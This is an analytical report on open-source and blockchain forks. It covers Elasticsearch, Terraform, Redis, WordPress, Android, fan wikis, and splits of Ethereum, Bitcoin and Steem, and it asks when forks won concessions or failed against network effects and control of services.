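Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies build into websites and use to search their own records. The company Elastic released it and Kibana, a companion program for displaying data, under the permissive Apache licence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch in 2015, called Amazon Elasticsearch Service.

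In January 2021 Elastic announced that, from version 7.11, users would have to choose between its own Elastic License and the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires a company that sells the program as a service to publish the code of everything it uses to run that service. The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the most widely accepted list of open-source licences, recognises neither licence as open source.

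In *Amazon*, a post from that month, Elastic accused AWS of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark and letting customers believe the two firms were partners. Elastic also believed that AWS had distributed code that a third party had copied from Elastic's paid product. AWS replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that "we didn't make them do anything". It said it had offered its own improvements to Elastic, that Elastic had promised in 2018 never to relicense the Apache code, and that Elastic simply wanted to keep other companies out of the hosting business.

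AWS published OpenSearch, its fork of Elasticsearch 7.10.2, in April 2021 and kept the Apache licence. AWS had promised that its customers would not need to change their own programs, but Elastic soon made switching harder for those who wanted to use new versions of Beats and Logstash, its tools for feeding data into Elasticsearch. Elastic (2021) announced that these tools would now check that they were connected to the genuine product, which it said would protect users from unexpected failures.

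On 29 August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a licence option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Less than three weeks later, AWS handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

### Terraform and OpenTofu, 2023

Companies use Terraform to set up servers and networks automatically from descriptions in text files. HashiCorp released it under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), a mild form of copyleft that covers changes to the original files. On 10 August 2023, the company moved future versions of Terraform and its other products to the Business Source License (BSL). HashiCorp wrote that it invested tens of millions of dollars a year in its open-source products, while some vendors exploited the work commercially and gave nothing substantial back.

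Under the BSL, Terraform's code remains public and companies may use it in their own business, but they may not sell a hosted or embedded version that competes with HashiCorp's products. Each release switches to the MPL after four years, according to the terms quoted in BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*, so the first restricted versions should become open source in 2027.

Opponents published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change, and more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed it. This was close to a direct test of a threat to fork, because the manifesto had a clear demand and a deadline. According to the manifesto, which Robertson quotes, the organisers created the fork after HashiCorp failed to respond by 25 August. They named it OpenTofu and put it under the Linux Foundation. It moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation,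 in April 2025, according to *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026).

HashiCorp did not reverse its licence change. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* reports that every release since Terraform 1.6.0 has used the BSL, and that IBM, which completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025, is now the licensor. Spacelift sells a competing service and is OpenTofu's largest contributor, but it acknowledges that most companies can keep using Terraform. This may explain why the threat of a fork failed. In the threshold model, the licence change greatly harmed a few competing vendors but had almost no effect on most users, so HashiCorp had little reason to expect many users to leave.

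Massow (2026), in *OpenTofu vs. Terraform*, put OpenTofu's total downloads at 9.8 million in March 2026, growing 300 per cent a year. OpenTofu clearly has users, but this figure may overstate how many, because a single company's automated systems can download the same program many times. Without a comparable figure for Terraform, it is also hard to tell how many users HashiCorp lost.

### Redis and Valkey, 2024

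Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so other programs can fetch it quickly. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, once responded to rumours of a licence change by writing that Redis "is, and will remain, BSD licensed". On 20 March 2024 the company, also called Redis, announced that version 7.4 and later would be released under the SSPL or a restrictive licence of its own. It complained that cloud providers were profiting from Redis and making it difficult to sustain the business that paid for its development.

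Eight days later the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 that kept the BSD licence. Its backers included AWS, Google and Oracle. Unlike OpenSearch and OpenTofu, it had many of the original project's developers from the start.

A smaller fork, Redict, also began that month. Its founder, Drew DeVault, chose a copyleft licence to protect users against another licence change. Most of the developers and companies that opposed the Redis change chose Valkey instead. DeVault closed Redict in November 2026 and advised its users to move to Valkey, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026).

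Redis added the AGPL on 1 May 2025, starting with version 8, but this did not bring everyone back. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that Cloud.gov, a US government platform for hosting agencies' software, is replacing Redis with Valkey and has given existing users until 15 January 2027 to move. Those users get Redis through AWS's ElastiCache service, so the decision may have more to do with what AWS supports than with the licence. Pham's *ValkeyConf 2026* (2026) reports that Valkey's number of individual contributors nearly doubled in 2026, although AI tools now help people to produce code faster than the maintainers can review it.

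### Who did the work before and after each split?

For *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster collected the commits (recorded sets of changes) in each project's main repository and worked out who employed the people who made them. The table counts regular contributors, those with at least ten commits for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch and at least five for the others. The "after" figures cover one year, or six months for Redis and Valkey.

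| Original project | Company's regular contributors' share of lines added, year before | Regular outside contributors, before | Regular outside contributors, after | The fork's regular contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 96% | 3 | 2 | OpenSearch: 9, including 7 from Amazon |
| Terraform | 93% | 2 | 2 | OpenTofu: 31, from 11 organisations |
| Redis | 80% | 12 | 0 | Valkey: 29, from 10 organisations |

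Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no outside developers to lose, but Redis lost all its regular ones. The 80 per cent in the table understates outsiders' work on Redis, because a few very large changes inflated the company's total. In the year before the licence change, regular outside contributors made 54 per cent of the commits to Redis, and the company's own regulars made 28 per cent. Of Valkey's 29 regular contributors, 18 had worked on Redis.

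Nobody who worked on OpenTofu in its first year had previously contributed to Terraform. OpenSearch started with nine people who had recently worked on Elasticsearch, five of them Amazon employees. In most of the successful early forks, the active developers moved to the new project. OpenTofu and OpenSearch survived without such a move because companies with a commercial reason to continue the software paid to maintain it.

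Commits leave out planning, support and other work, and Foster did not measure how many users each project had. Contributor totals can be a worse measure. OpenUK's *Redis reverts to open source* (2025) credits Valkey with more than 700 contributors in its first 14 months, but Willison's *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* (2024) gives the same figure for Redis just before the split. Valkey copied Redis's change history along with its code, so its total probably includes many people who only worked on Redis. Foster and Germonprez count just over 50 contributors in Valkey's first year.

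Foster and Germonprez published a longer study of the same three cases, *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), in the *Information Systems Journal*. They used netnography, which studies communities through what their members do and write online. They found that companies used accusations of freeriding to justify sudden, unilateral changes to who could use the project and how. Some members then rebelled by moving their work to a fork.

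Foster's earlier figures support those accusations for Elasticsearch and Terraform, to which outsiders contributed very little code, though developers may have had little wish to work for free on a program that one company controlled. The charge is much weaker for Redis, where employees of Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson were among the main contributors. The company could still object that cloud providers kept too much of the revenue, but that is a different complaint from failing to contribute, and some of the people who lost rights under the new licence had been doing much of the work.

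### Why did Elastic and Redis return to open licences?

Both companies returned to open source licences but said their earlier licence changes had succeeded. In its 2024 announcement, Elastic wrote that it had changed the licence knowing that a fork would follow, and that "it worked". It said Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two products. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), similarly wrote that the change "achieved our goal" because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork.

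Elastic's account has some earlier support, although companies have an obvious interest in describing a reversal as a success. In 2021 Elastic said that it was glad of Amazon's fork and of Amazon's promise to rename its service. The two companies settled their trademark lawsuit in February 2022, which left Elastic's own service as the only one sold under the Elasticsearch name on AWS. OpenSearch may therefore have helped to bring about Elastic's reversal by making it safer, because once AWS had invested in its own program, it had less reason to use new versions of Elastic's. In that case the fork would have influenced Elastic's decision, but not because users forced the company to back down.

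The evidence that a fork won a concession is stronger for Redis than for Elastic. Redis lost its regular outside contributors within six months and returned to an open licence after about 13 months, while Elastic took three and a half years. Trollope admitted that the move to a restrictive licence had hurt relations with the Redis community. But Valkey was not the only influence. Sanfilippo rejoined the company in November 2024 and helped to shape its plans, although he claimed at most a small part in the licence decision. Redis may also have had little to gain by keeping the restrictive licence. Foster cites an analysis in which Stephens, of the research firm RedMonk, found no evidence that relicensing improved companies' financial results.

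HashiCorp kept its new licence despite a lasting fork, so such a fork is not enough to force a reversal. Elastic returned to an open-source licence after losing almost no developers, so losing developers can't explain every reversal, though it might explain why Redis reversed its change and HashiCorp did not. Redis's fork, Valkey, probably hastened its decision, but with only three cases it is hard to separate the effect of the forks from everything else that happened to these companies.

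Elastic and Redis also restored only some of the permissions they had removed. Both chose the AGPL, which obliges cloud providers to share their changes, instead of the permissive licences they had used before. They kept their restrictive licences as alternatives, and neither company announced that outsiders would have a say in future changes. DeVault advised Redict's users against returning to Redis because Redis's contributor agreement could allow the company to relicense the program again.

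### Did the prospect of a fork deter anyone?

Elastic expected a fork and changed its licence anyway. HashiCorp and Redis changed theirs after OpenSearch had been forked from Elasticsearch, so they knew the same could happen to them. The threat of a fork is a weak deterrent when its likely leader is a competitor that the company would be happy to see leave. The threat may have stopped other companies from relicensing, but we might not know about them because they would have had little reason to announce a plan they had dropped.

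Some companies have restricted a program without changing its licence. Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, slowed the tool's public releases so that the open version lagged behind the customer version. Developers responded in January 2025 with a fork called OpenVox. Buoyant kept publishing the source code of Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, but from February 2024 it reserved the stable, ready-to-install versions for its customers. Linkerd belonged to a neutral foundation, but all its maintainers worked for Buoyant. In October 2024, Buoyant announced that the change had helped it to double its recurring revenue and become profitable, and it hired more people to work on Linkerd. Foster and Germonprez do not report a fork of Linkerd.

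Licences may also become less useful to vendors, because AI agents can now rebuild a program's behaviour without copying its code (Bleasel, 2026, *The value of open source*).

### Did power pass to users or to cloud companies?

Critics can reply that these forks mostly moved power from a software vendor to much larger cloud companies. OpenSearch fits this description best. Amazon started it and owned it for more than three years. Amazon employees wrote at least 80 per cent of the new lines of code in the first year, and about 63 per cent in the year before Amazon gave the project away. Ordinary users who disliked Elastic's control gained an open licence but little more say over the software.

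Control of Valkey is more widely spread, though still mostly among cloud companies. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine members of the committee that runs the project. Six work for companies that sell cloud services: two for AWS, including the chair, and one each for Google, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. The other three work for Apple, Ericsson and Percona. The committee reserves no seats for users, so they have to gain influence by contributing code or working for a company that does. The permissive licence also lets a cloud provider keep its improvements for its own paid service.

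Even so, users of Valkey are less dependent on a single company than they were with Redis. Jacob Murphy, a committee member who works for Google Cloud, argued at Valkey's 2026 conference that the project could continue even if one company changed its plans. Google benefits from this arrangement, but his argument is plausible because at least four other companies on the committee sell hosting and have their own reasons to keep Valkey going. Valkey's *Community* page also lists smaller hosting companies, such as DigitalOcean and Vultr, as participants. A customer who dislikes AWS's prices can therefore move to another host that offers the same software, or run it on their own machines. The SSPL made it difficult for hosts to compete in this way with new versions of Redis.

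The criticism applies less well to OpenTofu. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, three much smaller companies that sell services for managing Terraform, wrote about 80 per cent of OpenTofu's new code in the first year. They forked Terraform to protect their own businesses, and the fork gave HashiCorp's customers an open alternative.

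## When did network effects and control of services defeat a fork?

An open-source licence lets people take a project's code, but most of what surrounds the code stays with whoever controls the project. Robertson, who works for the web-hosting company Pantheon, compared seven forks in November 2026: Joomla, MariaDB, Backdrop, io.js, ClassicPress, OpenTofu and Valkey. All seven kept the code, but none took the name, trademark or main web domain. Robertson's *What does an open source license decide, and what doesn't it?* (2026) also lists access, roles and appeals among the things a licence leaves out.

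Joomla replaced Mambo, and Valkey drew developers away from Redis, even though neither fork kept the original name. Robertson thought the update channel was a more telling difference between the seven cases. A fork that still gets its updates from the old project's servers is only partly independent of that project.

### ClassicPress and the update channel

ClassicPress is a fork of WordPress, a free program for building websites. Scott Bowler founded it in 2018 for people who did not want WordPress's new editor, Gutenberg. WordPress sites get most of their extra features from plugins, and WordPress.org offers 78,000 plugins and themes, according to its announcement *Protect The Shire* (2026). ClassicPress can use many of the same plugins, which makes switching easier, but its sites still check WordPress.org for plugin updates.

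This dependence looked riskier after September 2024, when WordPress.org blocked the hosting company WP Engine from its update servers during a trademark dispute. WP Engine's customers had working sites and a full, legal copy of the WordPress code, but they could no longer update or install plugins from the usual dashboard. *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?* (Robertson, 2026) reports that WordPress.org told them to contact their host. WP Engine connected the same dashboard to its own update service and went to court to regain access to WordPress.org's. A site owner whose host offered no replacement service would have had to update by hand.

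The operator of an update channel can also replace the software it delivers. WP Engine owned Advanced Custom Fields, a popular plugin with a free version on WordPress.org. In October 2024 WordPress.org forked it as Secure Custom Fields and replaced the original with the fork. Robertson found that a routine update could then switch a site to the new plugin, and that keeping the original required a choice the owner might never see in the dashboard. Because its makers ran the update channel, the fork inherited users that most forks have to win one at a time.

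In the forum thread *ClassicPress Plugin Directory and WP API?*, a ClassicPress user who reported moving a couple of small sites without difficulty asked what would happen if WordPress.org blocked ClassicPress too. ClassicPress runs its own directory of plugins and themes, which WordPress.org cannot close, but the same user found that some plugins listed in both places had newer versions on WordPress.org. In *Plugin/theme updates directory integration*, ClassicPress contributors considered adding WordPress.org's listings to their own directory. One pointed out that WordPress.org stops providing information about a plugin once it closes it, so the contributors might not know what to tell users.

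A digital signature would let a site check who made an update, whichever server delivered it. Robertson (2026), in *Release signing can make a second WordPress update server safe to use*, argues that signatures make a second server safe but cannot force the owner of the first to serve anyone. WordPress's only listed signing key expired in April 2021, and since June 2024 its updater has skipped the signature check by default.

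A central server's operator can send an urgent fix to every site, which is a good case for having one. In June 2026 WordPress.org began a temporary 24-hour hold on new plugin and theme releases before automatic updates, to give it time to catch dangerous ones. Site owners would lose some of that protection if they spread across many servers, so a written rule about when the operator can cut someone off may be the better remedy. Robertson compared twelve open-source projects and found that the written rules on cutoffs covered registries or infrastructure accounts, but never the project itself.

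WordPress's leaders did not seem worried about losing users to a fork. In October 2024, during the dispute, WordPress co-founder Mullenweg encouraged anyone who disagreed with the project's direction to join a new fork called FreeWP (*Forking is Beautiful*, 2024). He may have been feigning confidence, but he probably would not have publicized the fork if he had expected many users to leave.

### How Google kept control of Android

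Google publishes the source code of Android, its operating system for phones and tablets, under the permissive Apache licence, so any manufacturer may fork it. By July 2018 about 80 per cent of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android, but Google still largely decided which versions reached the shops.

Part of Google's control over Android came from closed apps and services. The open code covers a phone's basic functions, but the Play Store belongs to Google. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), the Play Store supplied more than 90 per cent of the apps downloaded on Android devices. Manufacturers called it a "must-have", partly because buyers could not lawfully install it themselves. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, similarly combines open code with a closed store of add-ons.

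Google also kept closed some of the programming interfaces that developers use to connect their apps to its services. An app that relies on these interfaces may malfunction on a fork until someone pays to rewrite it. The gap between the closed interfaces and the open code grew throughout the years the Commission examined. A fork could therefore fall behind even if its developers changed nothing, because Google was moving useful functions out of the code they could copy.

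Google also used contracts to limit forks. Before a manufacturer could license the Play Store, it had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which required every device it sold with Android or a fork of Android to meet Google's compatibility standard, even devices without any Google apps. Suppose a manufacturer sells twenty models, earns the same from each and wants to try an incompatible fork on one. Without the agreement, it would risk only the profit on that model, but under the agreement it could lose the Play Store on the other nineteen even if the experiment succeeded. Manufacturers therefore could not try a fork on a small scale, which made it hard for any fork to build up the users and apps it needed.

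Google argued that incompatible versions of Android would harm everyone. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at the time, gave the example in *The Benefits & Importance of Compatibility* (2012) of a command that puts a phone to sleep for a certain number of milliseconds. If one manufacturer's version read the number as seconds, the phone would sleep a thousand times too long and Google Maps would run terribly. Customers would then leave Android, and developers would follow them. Rubin added that Google gave away the tests that catch such mistakes. The risk of losing customers this way is a good reason to test phones that are sold as Android phones or come with the Play Store, but a weaker reason to restrict phones with neither the Android name nor the Play Store, since buyers who disliked them would have less cause to blame Android.

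### The cancelled Acer phone and Amazon's Fire OS

Rubin published that argument on 14 September 2012, the day after Acer cancelled the Shanghai launch of its CloudMobile A800. The phone ran Aliyun, an operating system made by the Chinese internet company Alibaba. *Google forced Android partner Acer to cancel joint smartphone launch, Alibaba claims* (The Next Web, 2012) reported Alibaba's claim that Google had threatened to cancel Acer's licence to use Android. About 90 per cent of Acer's phones ran Android, according to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site. Acer would have risked nearly its whole phone business to launch one model.

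Google replied that members of the Open Handset Alliance, the companies behind Android, had promised not to sell incompatible versions of it, though they were free to join competing ecosystems. The promise therefore covered Aliyun only if Aliyun was a version of Android. Alibaba said it was a separate Linux-based system that could run some Android apps. Rubin replied, in a statement carried by MarTech's *Google*, that Aliyun contained the Android runtime, which runs apps, and had apparently come from Android. International Business Times' *Google Continues Its Opposition Against Aliyun OS* also quotes Rubin as saying that Alibaba's app store offered pirated Google apps. Rubin may have been right about the code, but Acer could not safely wait for a neutral party to decide.

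The same contracts limited Amazon's fork, Fire OS. Amazon could put it on its own tablets but also wanted other manufacturers to use it. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that using it would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

Google argued that Fire OS had other problems, including the lack of the Play Store. Amazon's Fire Phone gives that argument some support. Amazon launched it in 2014 under its own brand, so it did not need another manufacturer's consent, but withdrew it after about a year. Amazon's tablets have done better. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Appendix A Market outcomes*, includes Fire OS among the four main mobile operating systems available in the country over the last decade. People who mostly want to read and watch videos may miss Google's apps less on a cheap tablet than on their only phone.

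### What did the European courts decide?

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. It objected to three practices. Google had required manufacturers to install its search app and Chrome browser to get the Play Store, paid some companies not to install rival search apps, and blocked the sale of devices running unapproved forks of Android.

In 2022, the EU's General Court threw out the finding about the payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google then appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 and confirmed the reduced fine (CJEU, *Google Android*, 2026).

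According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), the General Court concluded from some of Google's internal documents that Google had designed its agreements partly to deny customers to developers of incompatible forks. The Commission also considered those forks a credible competitive threat. Google therefore took the threat seriously and responded by making it harder for manufacturers to leave. The ability to fork may have made Google more restrictive in this case.

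The ruling leaves Google considerable control, because Google may still require compatibility on devices that carry its apps. The Commission never objected to that requirement. The General Court thought Google could have protected its reputation less restrictively by using trademark law to keep the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices. The court did not require an estimate of what would have happened without the agreements. The case therefore establishes that the contracts took away potential customers for Fire OS, but not that Fire OS would have succeeded with those customers.

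Google's newer contracts rely more on money. In *Appendix C*, the CMA explains that a manufacturer in the UK that wants to use the Android name and logo must accept a compatibility commitment, then pay a fee for each device with Google's apps. Google pays manufacturers to display Search and Chrome prominently and gives them a share of its revenue. The CMA examined five manufacturers that made about 75 per cent of Android smartphones in the UK in 2024, and each received substantially more than it paid. The CMA concluded that these payments make it harder for a rival platform to enter the market. A company offering a fork would have to compensate manufacturers for the lost payments as well as the missing apps.

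### What did Huawei need in order to leave?

In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. Android's open-source licence still applied, and Huawei kept using the open code. Its Mate 30 phone, launched that September, ran Android without the Play Store.

Huawei's loss of Google's services mattered little in China, where phones had long come without them and people used Chinese app stores. Outside China, Huawei's phone sales collapsed. American restrictions on advanced chips, which tightened in 2020, caused part of that fall, but sales outside China had begun to drop before then. Huawei sold similar phones with the same open code in both markets, so the contrast is fairly good evidence that the missing services caused much of the fall.

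Huawei responded by building Huawei Mobile Services, which included an app store and replacements for Google's closed interfaces. In 2021 it moved its phones to its own system, HarmonyOS, which could still run Android apps at first. In 2024 it released a version without the Android code, so developers had to write new apps for it. By then Huawei was no longer maintaining a fork, but it had used one to keep selling phones while it built a replacement.

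Few companies could do what Huawei did. Huawei made its own phones, employed around 200,000 people and spent more than 100 billion yuan a year on research. It also had a huge home market that did not depend on Google, and a government that wanted Chinese alternatives to American technology. Alibaba had money and the same home market in 2012, but it needed a phone manufacturer, and Acer depended on Google. Huawei also had less to lose from selling incompatible phones, because the US government had already cut it off from Google's apps.

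### Why is it hard for a wiki to take its readers along?

The essay *Power, the social cost we keep talking past in #FOSS* argues that forking works very well for libraries and tools but is harder on social platforms, where a fork must also attract users, build trust and handle conflict. Video game wikis show the difference. Many are hosted by Fandom (formerly Wikia), a company that earns money from advertising. Most of their text carries a Creative Commons licence, so editors who dislike the advertisements may copy the articles to another site.

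They cannot take the web address, though, and Fandom normally keeps the old wiki online for new editors to continue. Search engines rank pages partly by the links that point to them, and years of links lead to the old address. The two copies start with almost the same text, so the new one's content does little to lift it above the old one. Readers may keep finding the old copy after most of its regular editors have left. Volunteers made a browser extension, Indie Wiki Buddy, that redirects readers from Fandom to independent wikis and can hide Fandom pages in search results. Demand for the tool suggests that search rankings lag behind the editors' move, but it does not measure how many readers the new wikis lose.

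Help from a game's owner can make up for a poor search ranking. When the editors of the RuneScape wiki left Fandom in 2018, the game's developer, Jagex, supported them, and players can now open the new wiki from inside the game. Editors of the World of Warcraft wiki had a harder time. They left Wikia, as Fandom was then called, in 2010 and started Wowpedia with another host, but Fandom bought that host's wiki business in 2018, and many of the editors moved again in 2023.

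### Different causes need different remedies

These forks lacked different things, and it helps to know which one is holding a fork back before trying to rescue it.

| What the fork lacks | A likely sign | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People like the fork but wait for others to move | A large user or sponsor that moves first, or links that send people to the fork |
| Add-ons and services | People try the fork and go back because something doesn't work | Open interfaces, or money to build replacements |
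| Companies free to sell it | Sellers refuse for fear of losing another product | Competition law |
| A known name | People cannot find the fork or do not trust it | Publicity, or a neutral owner for the trademark before any dispute |
| Maintainers | Fixes arrive late or not at all | Paid developers |

A fork that overcomes one obstacle may still fail because of another. Without Google's contracts, Fire OS might have gained manufacturers, but it would still have lacked the Play Store. Apache's OpenOffice had a famous name but too few developers, so winning the trademark would not necessarily have saved a weaker fork.

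Regulators can also order a company to open its services. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted such an order for Android, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted final decision requiring Google to implement measures*. The Commission expects the order to give rival AI assistants access to 11 Android features, including the ability to start an assistant by voice. This helps competitors reach people on Google's version of Android, but it does not give a fork the Play Store.

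Competition law can end a contract that blocks a fork, but it works slowly. An association of Google's competitors complained to the Commission in March 2013, and Google's final appeal failed more than thirteen years later. Someone has to pay to maintain the fork in the meantime.

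## What do blockchain splits show when the data is copied too?

A fork of ordinary software copies the code but usually not the accounts and records that users built up on the old service. A blockchain split copies those too, so someone who holds ten coins before the split has ten on each chain afterwards, controlled by the same secret key. Pearson, a writer on blockchains, contrasts this with Facebook, whose employees and shareholders can leave but cannot take the database with them.

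If forks mainly fail because users can't move their data, chain splits should do much better. *A Normative Dual-value Theory for Bitcoin and other Cryptocurrencies* (2019) argues that a split can get around the old currency's network effect because the new currency starts with all the old one's users. Splits are also easier to measure than other forks, because the two currencies trade separately and usually start with the same number of coins. The ratio of their prices therefore shows roughly how investors value each side. But it doesn't show how many people support each side, since investors with more money affect prices more, and holders can keep both currencies without choosing between them.

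### Who controls a blockchain?

Developers write the software but cannot make anyone install it. Miners choose which transactions go into each block. On some networks validators do this instead, and they qualify by holding coins or winning votes rather than by spending computing power. Exchanges, where people buy and sell coins, decide which side of a split to list and under what name. Holders decide which coins to keep. Anyone can run a node, a computer that checks new blocks and rejects those that break its rules.

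A new chain needs miners quickly. Bitcoin is designed to produce one block every ten minutes, but it adjusts mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks. If a tenth of the miners leave and keep the same adjustment rule, their chain produces a block every 100 minutes and takes 20 weeks to reach its first adjustment. Miners in turn depend on buyers, because they sell the coins they earn to pay for electricity.

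In *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*, Foytik, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran real Bitcoin software through 1,330 simulated disputes over a rule change to try to measure which participants matter most. They gave each participant an economic weight based on the coins it held and traded. Four large exchanges had about two-thirds of the total weight. In one run, a new chain started with 90 per cent of the computing power but 7 per cent of the economic weight, and lost. Individual users' nodes had no detectable effect.

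Foytik and colleagues partly built this result into the model, since their price formula counts economic weight more heavily than computing power. When they used Bitcoin's real two-week adjustment, the preference of the committed mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) was the best predictor of which side won, and economic weight was the second best.

### Ethereum and the DAO, 2016

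Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and also runs programs. In 2016 thousands of people put its currency, ether, into the DAO, an investment fund run by one of these programs. On 17 June an attacker used a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

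They proposed a one-off rule change to return the money. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent favoured it, but the voters held less than 6 per cent of all ether. Most miners adopted the change on 20 July. A minority objected that nobody should be able to rewrite the record, and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) describes this as the first persistent split of its kind.

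The side that changed the rules kept the name, because the Ethereum Foundation and most companies supported it. Ethereum Classic kept the original rules but had to find a new name and new backers. Within days an exchange listed its coins, which gave miners a reason to return. The coins soon traded at more than a tenth of ether's price, but by late 2025 they traded at less than 1 per cent of it.

Because the chains shared a history and code, someone could also take a payment made on one and repeat it on the other. Later splits therefore gave each chain its own identifier. Ethereum Classic also had too few miners to protect it well. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gathered enough computing power to reverse payments on it and spend the same coins twice.

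The objectors did not stop the reversal, but the split may have discouraged another. In November 2017 a bug in wallets made by the company Parity froze about 514,000 ether. A proposal to release the money met strong opposition, and Parity said it did not intend to split the network to recover it. This is unusually direct evidence that the risk of a split can prevent an intervention, though many opponents also disliked the proposal on principle. Other networks are still willing to intervene. Polygon Labs planned a rule change for 10 December 2026 to recover tokens from five blocked addresses linked to security incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026).

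### Bitcoin's dispute over block size, 2017

By 2017 Bitcoin's blocks, limited to one megabyte, were often full. Some companies and miners wanted a higher limit. Most developers preferred SegWit, a change to how blocks store signatures that would make room for more transactions. SegWit would take effect only if miners signalled support in 95 per cent of blocks, and many withheld it.

Its supporters then announced BIP-148, a user-activated plan under which their nodes would reject every block from 1 August that did not signal support for SegWit. This put more pressure on miners than an ordinary split would. Bitcoin software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, and older nodes would still accept SegWit blocks. If the stricter chain ever had more work behind it, those nodes would switch to it, and miners who had ignored the plan would lose everything they had earned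 since the split.

Miners gave way in July, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. BIP-148's deadline probably hastened their decision, but companies and miners with more than 80 per cent of the computing power had already agreed in May to accept SegWit in return for a later doubling of the block size, a plan known as SegWit2x. Bitcoin Well's *BIP-110 Is Dead*, on the blog of a company that sells bitcoin, credits BIP-148 with bending the industry "to the users' will". Foytik and colleagues also point to commitments from major companies, and argue that such campaigns work by persuading businesses, not by adding nodes.

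Supporters of larger blocks made their own split on 1 August. *Assessing Holistic Impacts of Major Events on the Bitcoin Blockchain Network* (2020) describes how they copied the whole blockchain to create Bitcoin Cash and raised the block size limit to eight megabytes. According to Foytik and colleagues, Bitcoin Cash began with roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the computing power, and an emergency rule that made mining easier helped it through the first weeks. Its price started at around a tenth of bitcoin's and briefly rose much higher, but had fallen below 1 per cent of bitcoin's by late 2025.

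SegWit2x looked far stronger, but its organisers cancelled it on 8 November, about a week before it was due. They still wanted larger blocks, but wrote that they had not built enough agreement and that going ahead could divide the community. Traders could already buy contracts on the two possible currencies, and they priced the SegWit2x one at less than a third of the other. Most of the miners and dozens of companies had signed up to the change, but they could not make holders value the resulting currency, and the prospect of a split restrained them.

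### Steem and Hive, 2020

Steem is a blockchain that stores blog posts and rewards their authors with tokens. Token holders elect 20 main "witnesses", who produce the blocks and decide which rule changes to adopt. Each holder can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and each vote carries the full weight of their tokens, so the largest united group can fill all 20 places.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit held a large stake from the network's early days, which it had promised not to use for voting. The witnesses feared that Sun would vote with the stake, so on 24 February they disabled its voting power. From Sun's point of view, they had frozen property he had just bought.

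On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex committed more than 42 million STEEM to voting, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Much of it belonged to their customers. With this support, Steemit restored its voting power and removed all 20 witnesses. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023) reports that Sun captured the entire committee within an hour. The next day, The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that Binance and Huobi had denied taking bribes and had withdrawn their votes. It also reported that several Steemit employees, including the lead blockchain developer, had resigned.

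Sun kept control of Steem, so the community left for a new chain, Hive. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) gave the launch date as 20 March and quoted Hive's organisers promising a "direct copy" with a few small upgrades. Hive copied people's posts and tokens but did not give Sun Steemit's stake. A split can therefore remove a controller's votes while keeping almost everyone else's property. Binance and Huobi supported the move, according to Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover*. Their support helped customers who kept their tokens on those exchanges.

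By the end of April, Hive's token was worth more than Steem's, and it still was in late 2025, though both had fallen far below their peaks. The split let users leave Sun's control, but the possibility of a split had not deterred him, and he kept the old network and its name. People who leave a blockchain also still own assets on the old one, and its controller may take them. In May 2020, Steem's new witnesses took about 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Hive supporters.

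### Bitcoin's two-block split, 2026

In October 2025 the developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin program, relaxed a default limit on storing non-financial data such as images. Opponents, who called such data spam, could switch to Bitcoin Knots, a modified version of Core with stricter settings, and stay on the same blockchain. Switching was an easy way to stop relying on Core's developers, but it could not stop miners from including the data. A proposal called BIP-110 would have banned much of it for about a year.

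The plan copied the tactic used in 2017. From block 961,632, supporters' nodes would reject any block that did not signal agreement. The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reports that only 51 of the previous 2,016 blocks (2.53 per cent) had signalled agreement, against a threshold of 55 per cent. The chain split on 8 August.

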